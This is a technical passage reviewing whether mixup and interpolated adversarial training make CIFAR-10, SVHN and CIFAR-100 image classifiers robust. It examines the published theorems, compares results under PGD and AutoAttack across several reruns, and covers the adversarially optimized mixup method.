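A theoretical explanation for the gain under FGSM comes from *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020). Their robustness results concern two classes, with labels y of 0 or 1. The network outputs a single logit f(x), which corresponds to a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−f(x))) for class 1. The loss is

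$$\ell(f(x),y)=\log\big(1+e^{f(x)}\big)-y\,f(x)$$

This loss is linear in the label. The loss on a label that is 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog therefore equals 0.7 times the loss for "cat" plus 0.3 times the loss for "dog". Zhang, Deng and colleagues use this to remove the soft labels from the mixup loss altogether:

$$L_{\mathrm{mix}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{\lambda,\,j}\;\ell\big(f(x_i+(1-\lambda)(x_j-x_i)),\,y_i\big)$$

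In this formula, each image keeps its own label and moves part of the way towards a random training image x_j. The mixing weight λ has a new distribution that favours values near 1, because a label is more likely to come from the image with the larger weight. If mixup draws λ uniformly, the new distribution has mean 2/3, so an image moves a third of the way towards x_j on average.

The next step is a Taylor expansion around the original image, in powers of 1 − λ. To second order, the mixup loss equals the ordinary loss plus three terms. The first depends on the gradient of f at x_i, the second on the square of that gradient, and the third on the curvature of f. Zhang, Deng and colleagues then make several assumptions:

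- The training images average to zero.
- The network is linear around each training image, with no constant offset, so f(x_i) = ∇f(x_i)ᵀx_i and the curvature term vanishes.
- The network classifies every training image correctly.

Under these assumptions, the second-order approximation to the mixup loss is at least

$$L_{\mathrm{std}}+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[m\,|p_i-y_i|\,\big|\nabla f(x_i)^{\top}x_i\big|+\frac{m^2}{2}\,p_i(1-p_i)\big(\nabla f(x_i)^{\top}x_i\big)^2\Big]$$

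where L_std is the ordinary loss and m is the average of 1 − λ, which is 1/3 for uniform mixing. Take an image of class 1 with a logit of 2. The network gives it a probability of 0.88, and the first penalty is 1/3 × 0.12 × 2, or about 0.08.

The loss under an attack has the same form. Suppose that the attacker may move an image by at most ρ in L2 distance, the ordinary straight-line distance. The worst such move follows the gradient, and to second order it raises the loss to

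$$\ell+\rho\,|p_i-y_i|\,\|\nabla f(x_i)\|_2+\frac{\rho^2}{2}\,p_i(1-p_i)\,\|\nabla f(x_i)\|_2^2$$

The two expressions match term by term if ρ = m R_i‖x_i‖, where R_i is the absolute cosine of the angle between the image and the gradient. The mixup loss is then approximately an upper bound on the adversarial loss for attacks of that size, so a network with a low mixup loss also has a low adversarial loss. The published theorem replaces ‖x_i‖ with a lower bound that holds for every training image, so its radius is somewhat smaller.

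For a network that is linear around x_i, R_i‖x_i‖ is the distance from the image to the decision boundary, as extrapolated from the gradient at x_i. With uniform mixing, the bound covers attacks that go up to a third of the way to that boundary, but it does not determine how far away the boundary is. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 fits inside an L2 ball of radius 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1. For the bound to cover that budget, the extrapolated boundary would have to be at least 5.2 away from every image.

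Zhang, Deng and colleagues measured R_i only on 100 artificial points in ten dimensions. For a small network, the lowest R_i rose from about 0.00002 to 0.061 during training, and several points ended above 0.8. The measurements support their claim that R_i tends to grow, but don't show how large it is for photographs.

### Why the bound does not extend to PGD

Zhang, Deng and colleagues claim robustness only against small attacks, which they say tend to be single-step, and leave PGD to future work. *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (2024) summarises their result as improved adversarial robustness and omits that restriction.

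FGSM and PGD-20 had the same budget on CIFAR-10, so the size of the attack cannot explain the results. But the expansion behind the bound relies on the gradient at the original image, as FGSM does, so it leaves out the changes in the gradient that PGD can exploit.

Suppose an image has a logit of 3, and each step of 1/255 along the initial gradient lowers it by 0.25. The linear approximation predicts a logit of 1 after eight steps (8/255), so the classification should not change. But suppose the gradient changes after two steps, when the logit is 2.5, and a new direction lowers the logit by 1 per step. PGD can follow that direction and reach −3.5 in the remaining six steps. Networks built from ReLU units (which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero) consist of many linear pieces, so the gradient changes wherever the attack crosses from one piece to another.

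The assumptions also differ from practice. Learned offsets, including those in batch-normalisation layers, generally break the identity f(x) = ∇f(x)ᵀx. A second-order expansion may be inaccurate a third of the way to another photograph. Zhang, Deng and colleagues found the approximation close to the true mixup loss, but they tested it on a two-dimensional toy dataset. *MixupE* (2022) shows that mixup implicitly regularises directional derivatives of all orders, so the first two orders are only part of its effect.

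Even an exact bound would be loose, because the mixup loss cannot reach zero. With two equally common classes and uniform mixing, half the pairs combine different classes, and the best possible predictions on those pairs have an average loss of 0.5. The overall loss is therefore at least 0.25. A misclassified image has a loss of at least ln 2, or 0.69, so an average adversarial loss of 0.25 is compatible with errors on up to 36% of the training images.

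The near-zero accuracies under PGD do not contradict the theorem, because the radius it covers may be far smaller than 4/255 or 8/255. A multi-step attack with a much smaller radius would be a fairer test of the theorem.

### Theorem 1 of Lamb and colleagues

Lamb and colleagues apply the same reasoning to interpolated adversarial training, which adds mixup to adversarial training. The trainer first attacks each training image x_i to obtain x̂_i, then mixes the attacked images and their labels. Call the resulting loss L_a. Theorem 1 states that

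$$L_a\;\ge\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\rho_i}\ell\big(f(\hat x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)+E_1+E_2,\qquad \rho_i=m\,R_i\,c\sqrt d$$

Here d is the number of input values, c√d is a lower bound on the length of every attacked image, and R_i is the absolute cosine of the angle between x̂_i and the gradient at x̂_i. E₁ and E₂ are approximation errors. The sum on the right is the loss after a second attack of radius ρ_i that starts where the first ended.

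The assumptions carry over from the earlier theorem, but they now apply to the attacked images. These images must average to zero, the network must be linear around each of them with no offset, and it must classify all of them correctly, which is harder than classifying the clean images correctly. For a misclassified image, the first-order penalty changes sign, so mixing favors a larger gradient there instead of a smaller one. The theorem also defines x̂_i as the worst perturbation within the budget, which PGD only approximates.

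The extra radius depends on how strong the mixing is, how long the image vectors are, and how closely each gradient aligns with its image. If the two are perpendicular, the extra radius is zero, and the theorem shows only that L_a is at least as large as the ordinary adversarial loss, apart from the errors. Lamb and colleagues conclude that adding mixup approximately preserves the effect of adversarial training and can strengthen it.

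That conclusion is stronger than the inequality. Plain adversarial training minimises the adversarial loss directly, so if both methods reached their minimum, mixup could not achieve a lower adversarial training loss at the original budget. On the training set, mixup could only do better against attacks that exceed that budget. Lamb and colleagues trained a pre-activation ResNet-18 at 8/255 and tested it with PGD-20 at 10/255. Its accuracy was 21.5% with mixup and 25.3% without, whereas a useful extra radius would have made accuracy higher with mixup.

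The theorem's errors could also matter. They become negligible as 1 − λ approaches zero, and Lamb and colleagues argue that λ tends to be close to 1 after the labels are rearranged. But its average is 0.75 in their example and 2/3 with the uniform mixing they used in their mixup experiments. The theorem does not quantify the errors, which may be negative.

Theorem 1 applies only to training images, so a network can meet its conditions and still suffer from robust overfitting. Lamb and colleagues prove a separate bound for unseen data, but it covers only the loss on clean images.

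### Linear or constant predictions

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Interpolation for Adversarial Training*, argue that mixup's effect on predictions harms robustness. In their view, a robust network's predictions should stay nearly the same everywhere near an image and change sharply between classes. Mixup instead trains the predicted probabilities to change in proportion to the mixture.

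They illustrated this by training a small network on 1,600 CIFAR-10 images from two classes, reduced to two dimensions. Adversarial training alone produced a sharp transition between the classes, and adding mixup made it gradual. They saw the same pattern in the predictions of a ResNet-18 trained on the full dataset.

A gradual transition alone need not cause errors. On the straight line from a picture of a cat to a picture of a dog, mixup's target for "cat" falls steadily from 1 to 0, while the probability from a network with constant predictions stays near 1 and then drops. A network that matches mixup's targets and one with constant predictions can both switch from "cat" to "dog" at the midpoint, in which case they classify the same points correctly. If the colour values of the two pictures differ by 100, a move of 8 towards the dog lowers mixup's target only from 1 to 0.92. PGD-20 makes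 a network trained with mixup alone misclassify almost every image, so the damaging perturbations probably lie in other directions, for which mixup supplies no targets.

Chen and colleagues agree with Zhang, Deng and colleagues that predictions should change little near each image, but the two groups disagree about whether mixup achieves this, partly because they start from different networks. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues compared mixup with ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and found that mixup gave smaller gradients between training images. Chen and colleagues compared it with adversarial training, which already makes predictions nearly constant around each image. Mixup could therefore flatten an ordinary network's predictions but make an adversarially trained network's predictions steeper near its training images.

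"Linear" also has two meanings here. The theorems assume that the logit is linear close to each image, whereas Chen and colleagues object to probabilities that are linear all the way from one class to another. A network's logit and probability cannot both be linear along the same stretch. If its probability for a class equals λ, its logit is ln(λ/(1 − λ)), which rises from 2.2 at λ = 0.9 to 4.6 at λ = 0.99. The theorems' assumption therefore holds less well near the training images as a network fits mixup's targets more closely.

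Chen and colleagues report mixed results. On CIFAR-10, adding ordinary mixup to adversarial training improved robustness under PGD-20. They attribute the gain to a larger supply of training images that the attack can still break, and argue that it came despite the linear behaviour mixup encourages. In their method, guided interpolation, fixing λ at 0.5 worked better than drawing it at random, which they take as further evidence that linearity hurts robustness. But fixing λ also changes how close the blended images are to the decision boundary, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of linearity.

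*Mixup Inference* (2019) treats linear behaviour as an advantage. Its method blends each incoming image with other images at test time, which shrinks a perturbation δ to λδ. The paper reports higher accuracy on CIFAR-10, even under an adaptive PGD attack. The result is weak evidence that linear predictions help a network that classifies attacked images directly, because the defence blends the images first and its random sampling makes robustness harder to measure.

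A direct test would keep the blended images the same and change only their labels. The target could follow λ, as in mixup, or jump from one class to the other at λ = 0.5. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues trained a pre-activation ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 both ways without adversarial training, but compared only clean accuracy, which was 95.76% with mixed labels and 94.83% with the label of the nearer image. Repeating the comparison with adversarial training and measuring robust accuracy with AutoAttack would test Chen and colleagues' objection. If they are right, the sharper labels should give higher robust accuracy. To test the gradient theory, one could measure how much the loss can rise within the budget around test images, for networks trained with and without mixup and with and without adversarial training. Mixup should reduce this rise in both cases if the theory is right, but increase it under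 adversarial training if Chen and colleagues are right.

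## Interpolated adversarial training

Mixup raises clean accuracy but leaves a network with almost no robustness to PGD, while adversarial training improves robustness but lowers clean accuracy. Lamb and colleagues combined the two in interpolated adversarial training. In their experiments, the method recovered between half and nine tenths of the clean accuracy lost through adversarial training, and in most cases robustness to PGD hardly changed. In later tests with AutoAttack, robustness always fell, by between about two and about forty percentage points.

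### One training step

Each update has four steps:

1. The trainer blends random pairs of clean images, blends their labels with the same weights, and computes the loss on the result, L_c.
2. The trainer runs PGD on each clean image separately, before any blending, to raise the loss for that image's own label.
3. The trainer blends random pairs of attacked images and their labels, and computes a second loss, L_a.
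4. The trainer averages the two losses and updates the network's weights once.

If x̂_i is the attacked version of image x_i, the losses are

$$L_{\mathrm{IAT}}=\tfrac12\,(L_c+L_a),\qquad L_a=\mathbb{E}\;L\big(\theta,\;\lambda\hat x_i+(1-\lambda)\hat x_j,\;\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j\big)$$

and L_c has the same form with clean images. Without the blending, this is the equal mixture of clean and adversarial loss (w = 0.5). Lamb and colleagues use that mixture as their baseline, so the comparison measures what blending adds to a network that already trains on clean images. It does not compare their method with training on adversarial examples alone.

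Training ran for 200 epochs and used seven PGD steps of size 2/255, a budget of 8/255, and λ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A second version uses manifold mixup, applied either to the images or after the first or second block of layers. Blending takes almost no computation compared with the attack, so either version needs about as much computation as the baseline.

### How blending shrinks the perturbation

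In the earlier mixup example, colour values of 200 in a picture of a cat and 100 in a picture of a dog blend to 170 with λ = 0.7. Suppose that the attack raises the cat's value by the full budget, to 208, and lowers the dog's to 92. The attacked images then blend to

$$0.7\times208+0.3\times92=173.2$$

The blended value has moved by only 0.7ε − 0.3ε = 0.4ε, or 3.2. If both perturbations had pointed upwards, it would have moved by the full 8. At λ = 0.5, opposite perturbations cancel completely.

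When two full-size perturbations have opposite signs, mixing them with weight λ leaves a perturbation of size |2λ − 1|ε. If the signs agree half the time and λ is uniform, the average size is 0.75ε, or 6 steps out of a possible 8. The mixed perturbation always stays within the budget ε but often uses only part of it.

Its direction may also be wrong. PGD computed the cat picture's perturbation from gradients at the cat picture, and the network's gradients at the blend can be quite different. *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses* (Lau, Liu and colleagues, 2021) points out that the average of two worst-case perturbations need not be the worst case for the averaged image. For example, the dog picture's perturbation may lower the score for "dog" by raising the score for "cat", which partly undoes the attack on the cat.

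The network therefore trains against a weaker attack than the budget allows. This should favour clean accuracy over robustness, but the theorem of Lamb and colleagues suggests that blending approximately preserves the effect of adversarial training if the theorem's assumptions hold.

### The original results

The accuracies below are from Lamb and colleagues. All attacks have a budget of 8/255, and "baseline" means training on an equal mixture of clean and adversarial loss without blending.

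| Dataset and network | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-7 | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wide | Baseline | 87.68% | 58.13% | 49.03% | 45.13% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | Interpolated, mixup | 93.55% | 66.17% | 50.12% | 45.11% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | Interpolated, manifold mixup | 93.52% | 64.82% | 49.92% | 44.82% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Baseline | 85.88% | 51.44% | 42.24% | 39.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Interpolated, mixup | 89.88% | 59.29% | 44.57% | 38.38% |
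| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Interpolated, manifold mixup | 89.70% | 57.52% | 44.22% | 38.20% |
| SVHN, wide | Baseline | 93.86% | 70.90% | 53.03% | 46.53% |
| SVHN, wide | Interpolated, mixup | 96.53% | 77.92% | 54.26% | 41.60% |
| SVHN, wide | Interpolated, manifold mixup | 96.62% | 77.70% | 57.39% | 47.21% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | Baseline | 94.73% | 73.22% | 53.00% | 45.60% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | Interpolated, mixup | 96.37% | 76.43% | 52.31% | 45.38% |
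| SVHN, ResNet-18 | Interpolated, manifold mixup | 96.39% | 75.05% | 53.38% | 45.87% |

On CIFAR-10 with the wide network, mixup cut the error on clean images from 12.32% to 6.45%, while the error under PGD-20 stayed near 54.9%. Ordinary training reached 95.57% clean accuracy on this network, so mixup recovered about three quarters of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. On ResNet-18 it recovered about half. Neural architecture search, which automates network design, had reached similar figures on CIFAR-10 (93.2% clean accuracy and 50.1% accuracy under PGD-7), but it required training 9,360 networks.

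The main exception is the wide network on SVHN, where the mixup version's error under PGD-20 rose from 53.47% to 58.40%. The reported spread is about half a point for each figure, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. Manifold mixup avoided this increase and gave nearly the same clean accuracy.

The advantage of blending also tends to shrink as the attack gets stronger. On the wide CIFAR-10 network, mixup was 8.0 points ahead of the baseline under FGSM, 1.1 points ahead under PGD-7 and level under PGD-20. On the wide SVHN network, it went from 7.0 points ahead to 4.9 points behind. If judged by PGD-7, the attack used in training, the method would have looked more robust than the baseline in three of the four cases.

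### Why clean accuracy might rise

Lamb and colleagues suggest that blending raises clean accuracy by supplying more training images and by leading the network to compress its features.

To test the second idea, they repeated their experiment on memorising random labels from frozen features. Accuracy was 71.00% on features from interpolated adversarial training, 97.00% on those from ordinary adversarial training and 64.17% on those from manifold mixup alone. Features from interpolated adversarial training therefore kept much less incidental detail than those from ordinary adversarial training, as the explanation predicts. But this experiment used only the manifold version, and plain mixup raised clean accuracy by the same amount, so compression may accompany the gain without causing it.

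They also compared the size of the weights in a six-layer network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. Adversarial training made the weights larger in every layer, and blending reduced or prevented the increase. Smaller weights are generally associated with simpler functions and less overfitting, which is consistent with the gain in clean accuracy. However, this network was much smaller and simpler than those in the main experiments.

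### Longer attacks, other budgets and transferred examples

Lamb and colleagues ran three further checks on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. In the first, they attacked the model with up to 1,000 PGD steps, using a budget of 5/255 instead of 8/255.

| Steps | Baseline | Interpolated, mixup | Interpolated, manifold mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.65% | 58.71% | 59.26% |
| 20 | 56.32% | 54.97% | 56.77% |
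| 100 | 56.20% | 54.58% | 56.49% |
| 1,000 | 56.17% | 54.44% | 56.40% |

Accuracy hardly changed between 100 and 1,000 steps for any of the three networks, and this attack found few further adversarial examples after the first 20 steps. The mixup version went from 1.1 points ahead of the baseline at five steps to 1.7 behind at 1,000, while the manifold version stayed slightly ahead.

*Mixup Inference* found a somewhat larger decline at a budget of 8/255. It trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with interpolated adversarial training, using equal numbers of clean and adversarial examples. Clean accuracy was 89.7%, close to the original ResNet-18 result. On 1,000 test images, accuracy fell from 46.7% under PGD-10 to 43.5% under PGD-50 and 42.5% under PGD-200. The experiments included no ordinary adversarially trained network for comparison.

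The second check varied the budget while keeping the attack at 20 steps. The table adds the clean results and those at 5/255 and 8/255 for comparison.

| Budget | Baseline | Interpolated, mixup | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 85.88% | 89.88% | +4.0 |
| 1/255 | 78.56% | 82.10% | +3.5 |
| 2/255 | 71.46% | 74.43% | +3.0 |
| 5/255 | 56.32% | 54.97% | −1.4 |
| 8/255 | 39.00% | 38.38% | −0.6 |
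| 10/255 | 25.34% | 21.51% | −3.8 |

Blending helped against small perturbations but hurt against large ones. On these figures, someone who expects attacks of at most 2/255 would prefer the interpolated network. However, training the baseline with a smaller perturbation budget would probably raise its clean accuracy too, and the experiment did not test this.

The third check was a transfer attack. If a network's gradients mislead PGD, adversarial examples made on another network may work better against it than its own. At 10/255, the mixup version had 21.5% accuracy on its own adversarial examples, 51.3% on those from the baseline and 48.7% on those from the manifold version. A network's own examples were also the most damaging at 2/255 and 5/255. At 50/255, PGD succeeded on every image.

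These results are evidence against severe gradient masking, but only for the ResNet-18, because none of the three checks covered the wide network. A longer PGD attack also cannot replace AutoAttack, because it still maximizes only the cross-entropy loss.

### The rerun with AutoAttack

Chen and colleagues reran interpolated adversarial training on CIFAR-10 to compare it with their own method, guided interpolation, and with adversarial training on adversarial examples alone. They trained for 60 epochs with ten-step PGD and tested with AutoAttack. "Best" and "last" refer to checkpoints.

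| Network and checkpoint | Training | Clean | PGD-20 | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, best | Adversarial only | 81.72% | 51.05% | 49.86% | 47.25% |
| ResNet-18, best | Interpolated | 90.61% | 41.11% | 41.93% | 36.43% |
| ResNet-18, last | Adversarial only | 84.77% | 45.47% | 45.90% | 43.28% |
| ResNet-18, last | Interpolated | 90.53% | 39.50% | 40.43% | 35.10% |
| WRN-32-10, best | Adversarial only | 86.73% | 53.66% | 53.66% | 50.96% |
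| WRN-32-10, best | Interpolated | 95.79% | 50.85% | 49.53% | 11.51% |
| WRN-32-10, last | Adversarial only | 86.88% | 47.94% | 48.12% | 45.82% |
| WRN-32-10, last | Interpolated | 96.55% | 47.37% | 48.50% | 3.87% |

On ResNet-18 at the best checkpoint, interpolated training gained 8.9 points of clean accuracy and lost 10.8 points under AutoAttack. PGD-20 alone would have shown most of that loss. On the wide network, the two methods differed by only 2.8 points under PGD-20 but by 39.5 under AutoAttack.

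### The two baselines

For the ResNet-18, the original experiment and the rerun agree fairly well about interpolated adversarial training. They disagree about what to compare it with.

| Source | Training | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamb and colleagues | Interpolated | 89.88% | 38.38% |
| Chen and colleagues, best | Interpolated | 90.61% | 41.11% |
| Chen and colleagues, last | Interpolated | 90.53% | 39.50% |
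| Lamb and colleagues | Clean and adversarial | 85.88% | 39.00% |
| Chen and colleagues, best | Adversarial only | 81.72% | 51.05% |
| Chen and colleagues, last | Adversarial only | 84.77% | 45.47% |

Under PGD-20, the results for interpolated training lie within three points of one another, while those for the baselines differ by up to twelve points. Interpolated training seems not to reduce robustness compared with the weaker baseline, but it reduces it by six to ten points compared with the stronger one.

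The clean images in the original baseline may explain part of the difference. In the 2023 conference paper that introduced Generalist, Wang and colleagues found that giving clean images half the weight in the loss lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD-20 from 48.29% to 44.51%. On a wide network, accuracy barely changed, from 49.01% to 48.95%.

Robust overfitting may explain another part. In the rerun, the adversarial-only ResNet-18 lost 5.6 points under PGD-20 between its best and last checkpoints, while the interpolated one lost 1.6. Comparing last checkpoints therefore favours interpolated training. Lamb and colleagues do not state which checkpoint they used, but they cut the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150 of 200, as Rice and colleagues did when they observed robust overfitting. The wide baseline of Lamb and colleagues scored much like the adversarial-only network of Mądry and colleagues,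 which had 45.8% accuracy under PGD-20. Clean images are therefore unlikely to be the only reason for the baseline's low robustness.

At the last checkpoint, the rerun reproduces the original finding for the wide network. Accuracy under PGD-20 was 47.37% with interpolated training and 47.94% with adversarial-only training, so by that measure blending barely reduced robustness. But under AutoAttack, accuracy was 3.87% with interpolated training and 45.82% with adversarial-only training.

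### Whether the wide network in the rerun is the same model

The collapse to 11.51% could mean that interpolated adversarial training fails on wide networks in general, or that this network trained badly. Its clean accuracy suggests the second. The original wide network reached 93.55%, while the rerun's reached 95.79% at its best checkpoint and 96.55% at its last, which is close to the 96.75% that Lamb and colleagues obtained from mixup without adversarial training. The rerun's network is four layers deeper, but that seems too small a change to explain the gap.

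Besides being more accurate on clean images, the rerun's network beat the original by 5.7 points under PGD-20 at the best checkpoint. The PGD-20 gain probably reflects gradient masking, because the network kept so little accuracy under AutoAttack.

A closer check is not possible because the appendix in which Chen and colleagues describe their baselines gives neither the mixing distribution for interpolated adversarial training nor the share of clean images. Either could affect the results. A larger share of clean images, for instance, would tend to raise clean accuracy and train the model less to resist attacks. Their results for ResNet-18 are easier to trust, because clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD-20 are both close to the original figures.

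### Other AutoAttack tests

Two other groups, Lau and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, each retrained the method to compare it with their own and tested it with AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

| Source and network | Training | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues, ResNet-18 | Adversarial only | 84.15% | 49.85% | 44.71% |
| Lau and colleagues, ResNet-18 | Interpolated | 86.45% | 47.88% | 41.27% |
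| Wang and colleagues, ResNet-18 | Adversarial only | 84.32% | 48.29% | 44.37% |
| Wang and colleagues, ResNet-18 | Clean and adversarial | 87.84% | 44.51% | 40.06% |
| Wang and colleagues, ResNet-18 | Interpolated | 84.60% | 40.83% | 35.13% |
| Wang and colleagues, WRN-32-10 | Adversarial only | 87.32% | 49.01% | 46.11% |
| Wang and colleagues, WRN-32-10 | Clean and adversarial | 89.27% | 48.95% | 44.81% |
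| Wang and colleagues, WRN-32-10 | Interpolated | 87.93% | 50.55% | 43.80% |

The wide network did not collapse here, although it has the same architecture as the one in the rerun. It kept 43.80% accuracy under AutoAttack and 56.52% under the gradient-free Square Attack alone. Gradient attacks lowered accuracy more than Square Attack did, so there is no sign of severe gradient masking. In the 2025 journal version, Wang and colleagues report slightly different results for the wide network, with 88.04% clean accuracy and 42.23% under AutoAttack. These results suggest that the method does not inevitably cause collapse on this architecture.

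In the conference paper, PGD-20 still gave the wrong ranking for the wide network. Interpolated training scored 1.5 points above adversarial-only training under PGD-20, but 2.3 points below it under AutoAttack.

Only the tests by Wang and colleagues include a baseline that also trains on clean images, which is needed to isolate the effect of blending under AutoAttack. In these tests, blending lowered both clean accuracy and robustness on both networks. On ResNet-18, clean accuracy fell by 3.2 points and accuracy under AutoAttack by 4.9. This contradicts the original finding that blending raised clean accuracy by 4.0 points on a similar network.

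Their training settings may be responsible. According to the journal version, Wang and colleagues used a weight decay (a penalty on large weights) of 0.0035 for ResNet-18, seven times the value in the rerun by Chen and colleagues. Mixup also regularizes the network, and the two together may have kept it from fitting the training images well. Wang and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached only 84.60% clean accuracy, compared with 89.7% to 90.6% for the residual networks in three other experiments.

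The test by Lau and colleagues has a different limitation, because they used very weak mixing. They set the parameter of the Beta distribution to 0.1, which gives one of the two images at least 90% of the weight in about four draws out of five, compared with one in five for uniform mixing. This could explain why clean accuracy rose less (2.3 points) and accuracy under AutoAttack fell less (3.4 points) than in the rerun on the same kind of network.

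All three groups stood to gain if their own methods did better, and had little reason to tune interpolated adversarial training carefully. Poor tuning could well explain the low clean accuracy that Wang and colleagues found on ResNet-18. It explains the rerun by Chen and colleagues less convincingly, because their ResNet-18 had higher clean accuracy than the original and still lost 10.8 points under AutoAttack.

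In all five CIFAR-10 comparisons with adversarial-only training, counting each network once, interpolated training lost more points under AutoAttack than it gained on clean images. The method therefore seems to trade robustness for clean accuracy, and the original finding of almost no loss of robustness depended on a weak baseline and on PGD. It is less certain how much of the loss comes from blending and how much from the clean images, because the one study that separates them under AutoAttack did not reproduce the gain in clean accuracy.

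### CIFAR-100 and other kinds of attack

Results on CIFAR-100 are more mixed. With ResNet-18, Lau and colleagues found that interpolated training raised clean accuracy from 57.72% to 61.86% but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 22.08% to 19.69%. Wang and colleagues, also using ResNet-18, found that it lowered clean accuracy from 60.10% to 57.04% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 23.87% to 15.50%. On their wide network, it raised clean accuracy from 57.74% to 63.21% but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 25.64% to 18.89%. The equal mixture without blending scored higher on both measures on that network, at 63.75% and 22.98%.

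Interpolated training may help against types of attack not used in training. Lau and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks with an elastic attack, which warps the image instead of changing each colour value independently. Accuracy was 59.09% with interpolated training and 45.16% with adversarial-only training. Interpolated training also gave 4.4 points higher accuracy under an attack that alters the image's JPEG compression, and 4.2 points higher under an attack limited in L2 distance.

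The L2 result did not hold up consistently. Wang and colleagues ran AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 128/255. On their wide network, accuracy under attack was 59.66% with interpolated training, 55.46% with the equal mixture and 53.97% with adversarial-only training. On ResNet-18 the order reversed, with interpolated training at 51.39%, the equal mixture at 54.97% and adversarial-only training at 56.99%.

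## Mixing before, after or during the attack

Interpolated adversarial training attacks the images and then blends them, and the blending weakens the perturbations. Blending first and attacking the result avoids this, as does attacking both source images through the blend. Wang and colleagues used interpolated adversarial training as a baseline in 2025 but tested neither alternative, so the evidence for each comes mainly from the people who proposed it.

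### Three procedures

*Adversarially Optimized Mixup for Robust Classification* (Bunk, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2021) compared three ways of combining mixup with PGD. Each starts from two training images x_i and x_j, their labels and a mixing weight λ.

- Mix then attack: the trainer blends the images and their labels, then runs PGD on the blend to raise its loss against the blended label. Rice and colleagues used this order in their mixup experiment.
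- Attack then mix: the trainer runs PGD on each image separately and then blends, as in interpolated adversarial training.
- Joint optimisation: the trainer gives each image its own perturbation and blends the two perturbed images at every PGD step. The loss at the blend then determines how both perturbations change.

In joint optimisation, the network trains on

$$x_m'=\lambda(x_i+\delta_i)+(1-\lambda)(x_j+\delta_j),\qquad \|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,\quad \|\delta_j\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

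Attack then mix produces points of the same form, but it computes δ_i and δ_j without using the blend. In the earlier example, colour values of 200 and 100 blended to 170 with λ = 0.7, and two opposite perturbations moved the blend only to 173.2. If a higher value raises the loss at the blend, joint optimisation moves the two values to 208 and 108, which blend to 178. Mix then attack also reaches 178, by adding 8 to 170.

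### Which points each attack can reach

Bunk and colleagues argue that their joint attack searches a larger region than the other two, which is true only if λ can change during the attack. With λ fixed, the perturbation of the blend is λδ_i + (1 − λ)δ_j, which cannot exceed the budget ε. Setting δ_i = δ_j can produce any perturbation within the budget, so the joint attack can reach exactly the same points as mixing first and then attacking.

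The two attacks also take nearly the same steps. If g is the gradient of the loss at the blend, the gradients for the two perturbations are λg and (1 − λ)g, which have the same signs. PGD uses only the signs, so it moves both perturbations in the same direction. Otherwise, the joint attack differs only in averaging two random starting points and clipping each perturbation separately.

### The learned mixing weight

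In the full method, the attack also changes λ. This lets it slide the blend along the line between the two images while perturbing it, so it can reach the boxes of size ε around a whole stretch of that line. Bunk and colleagues keep λ between a lower limit κ = 0.65 and 1 by writing it as

$$\lambda=\kappa+(1-\kappa)\,\sigma(\gamma),\qquad \sigma(\gamma)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma}}$$

They draw a starting λ from a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, redraw it until it is at least κ, and compute the matching γ. At each PGD step, they move γ by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss.

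If λ starts at 0.9 (γ = 0.92) and each step changes γ by 0.5, five downward steps bring γ to −1.58 and λ to 0.71. A blend of colour values 200 and 100 then moves from 190 to 171. This change of 19, before any perturbation is added, is more than twice the usual budget.

The label changes with λ, so the attack cannot succeed just by moving the blend towards the other class. It has to find a blend on which the network's prediction differs greatly from the blend's label. The choice of loss therefore matters. Cross-entropy equals the KL divergence between label and prediction plus the entropy of the label, which is higher when the label is more evenly spread. That entropy is 0.33 for a label of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.61 for a label of 0.7 and 0.3. An attack that maximises cross-entropy could raise the loss by making the label more even, without finding a worse prediction. Bunk and colleagues use the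 KL divergence, which leaves out the entropy.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The main experiment used a pre-activation ResNet-18, a budget of 8/255 and five PGD steps of 4/255. Bunk and colleagues chose the optimiser and learning rate so that plain adversarial training did well after its last epoch, which makes it a fairly strong baseline. They trained plain adversarial training for 80 epochs and the mixup methods for 100. "Shared" in the table means an image keeps the same perturbation in both blends it enters in a batch.

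| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack only, no mixing | 83.3% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| Mix then attack | 78.5% | 52.1% | 47.1% |
| Attack then mix | 82.5% | 49.9% | 46.6% |
| Joint, fixed λ, shared perturbations | 82.3% | 51.5% | 47.6% |
| Joint, fixed λ, separate perturbations | 80.5% | 52.4% | 48.2% |
| Joint, learned λ, shared perturbations | 81.6% | 52.9% | 48.3% |
| Joint, learned λ, separate perturbations | 79.8% | 54.1% | 48.7% |

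The AutoAttack figures come from a setting with fewer steps and queries than the standard version. For the full joint method, the standard version gave 48.6%, almost the same as the reduced setting. Square Attack rarely found adversarial examples that the gradient attacks had missed, so there is little sign of gradient masking.

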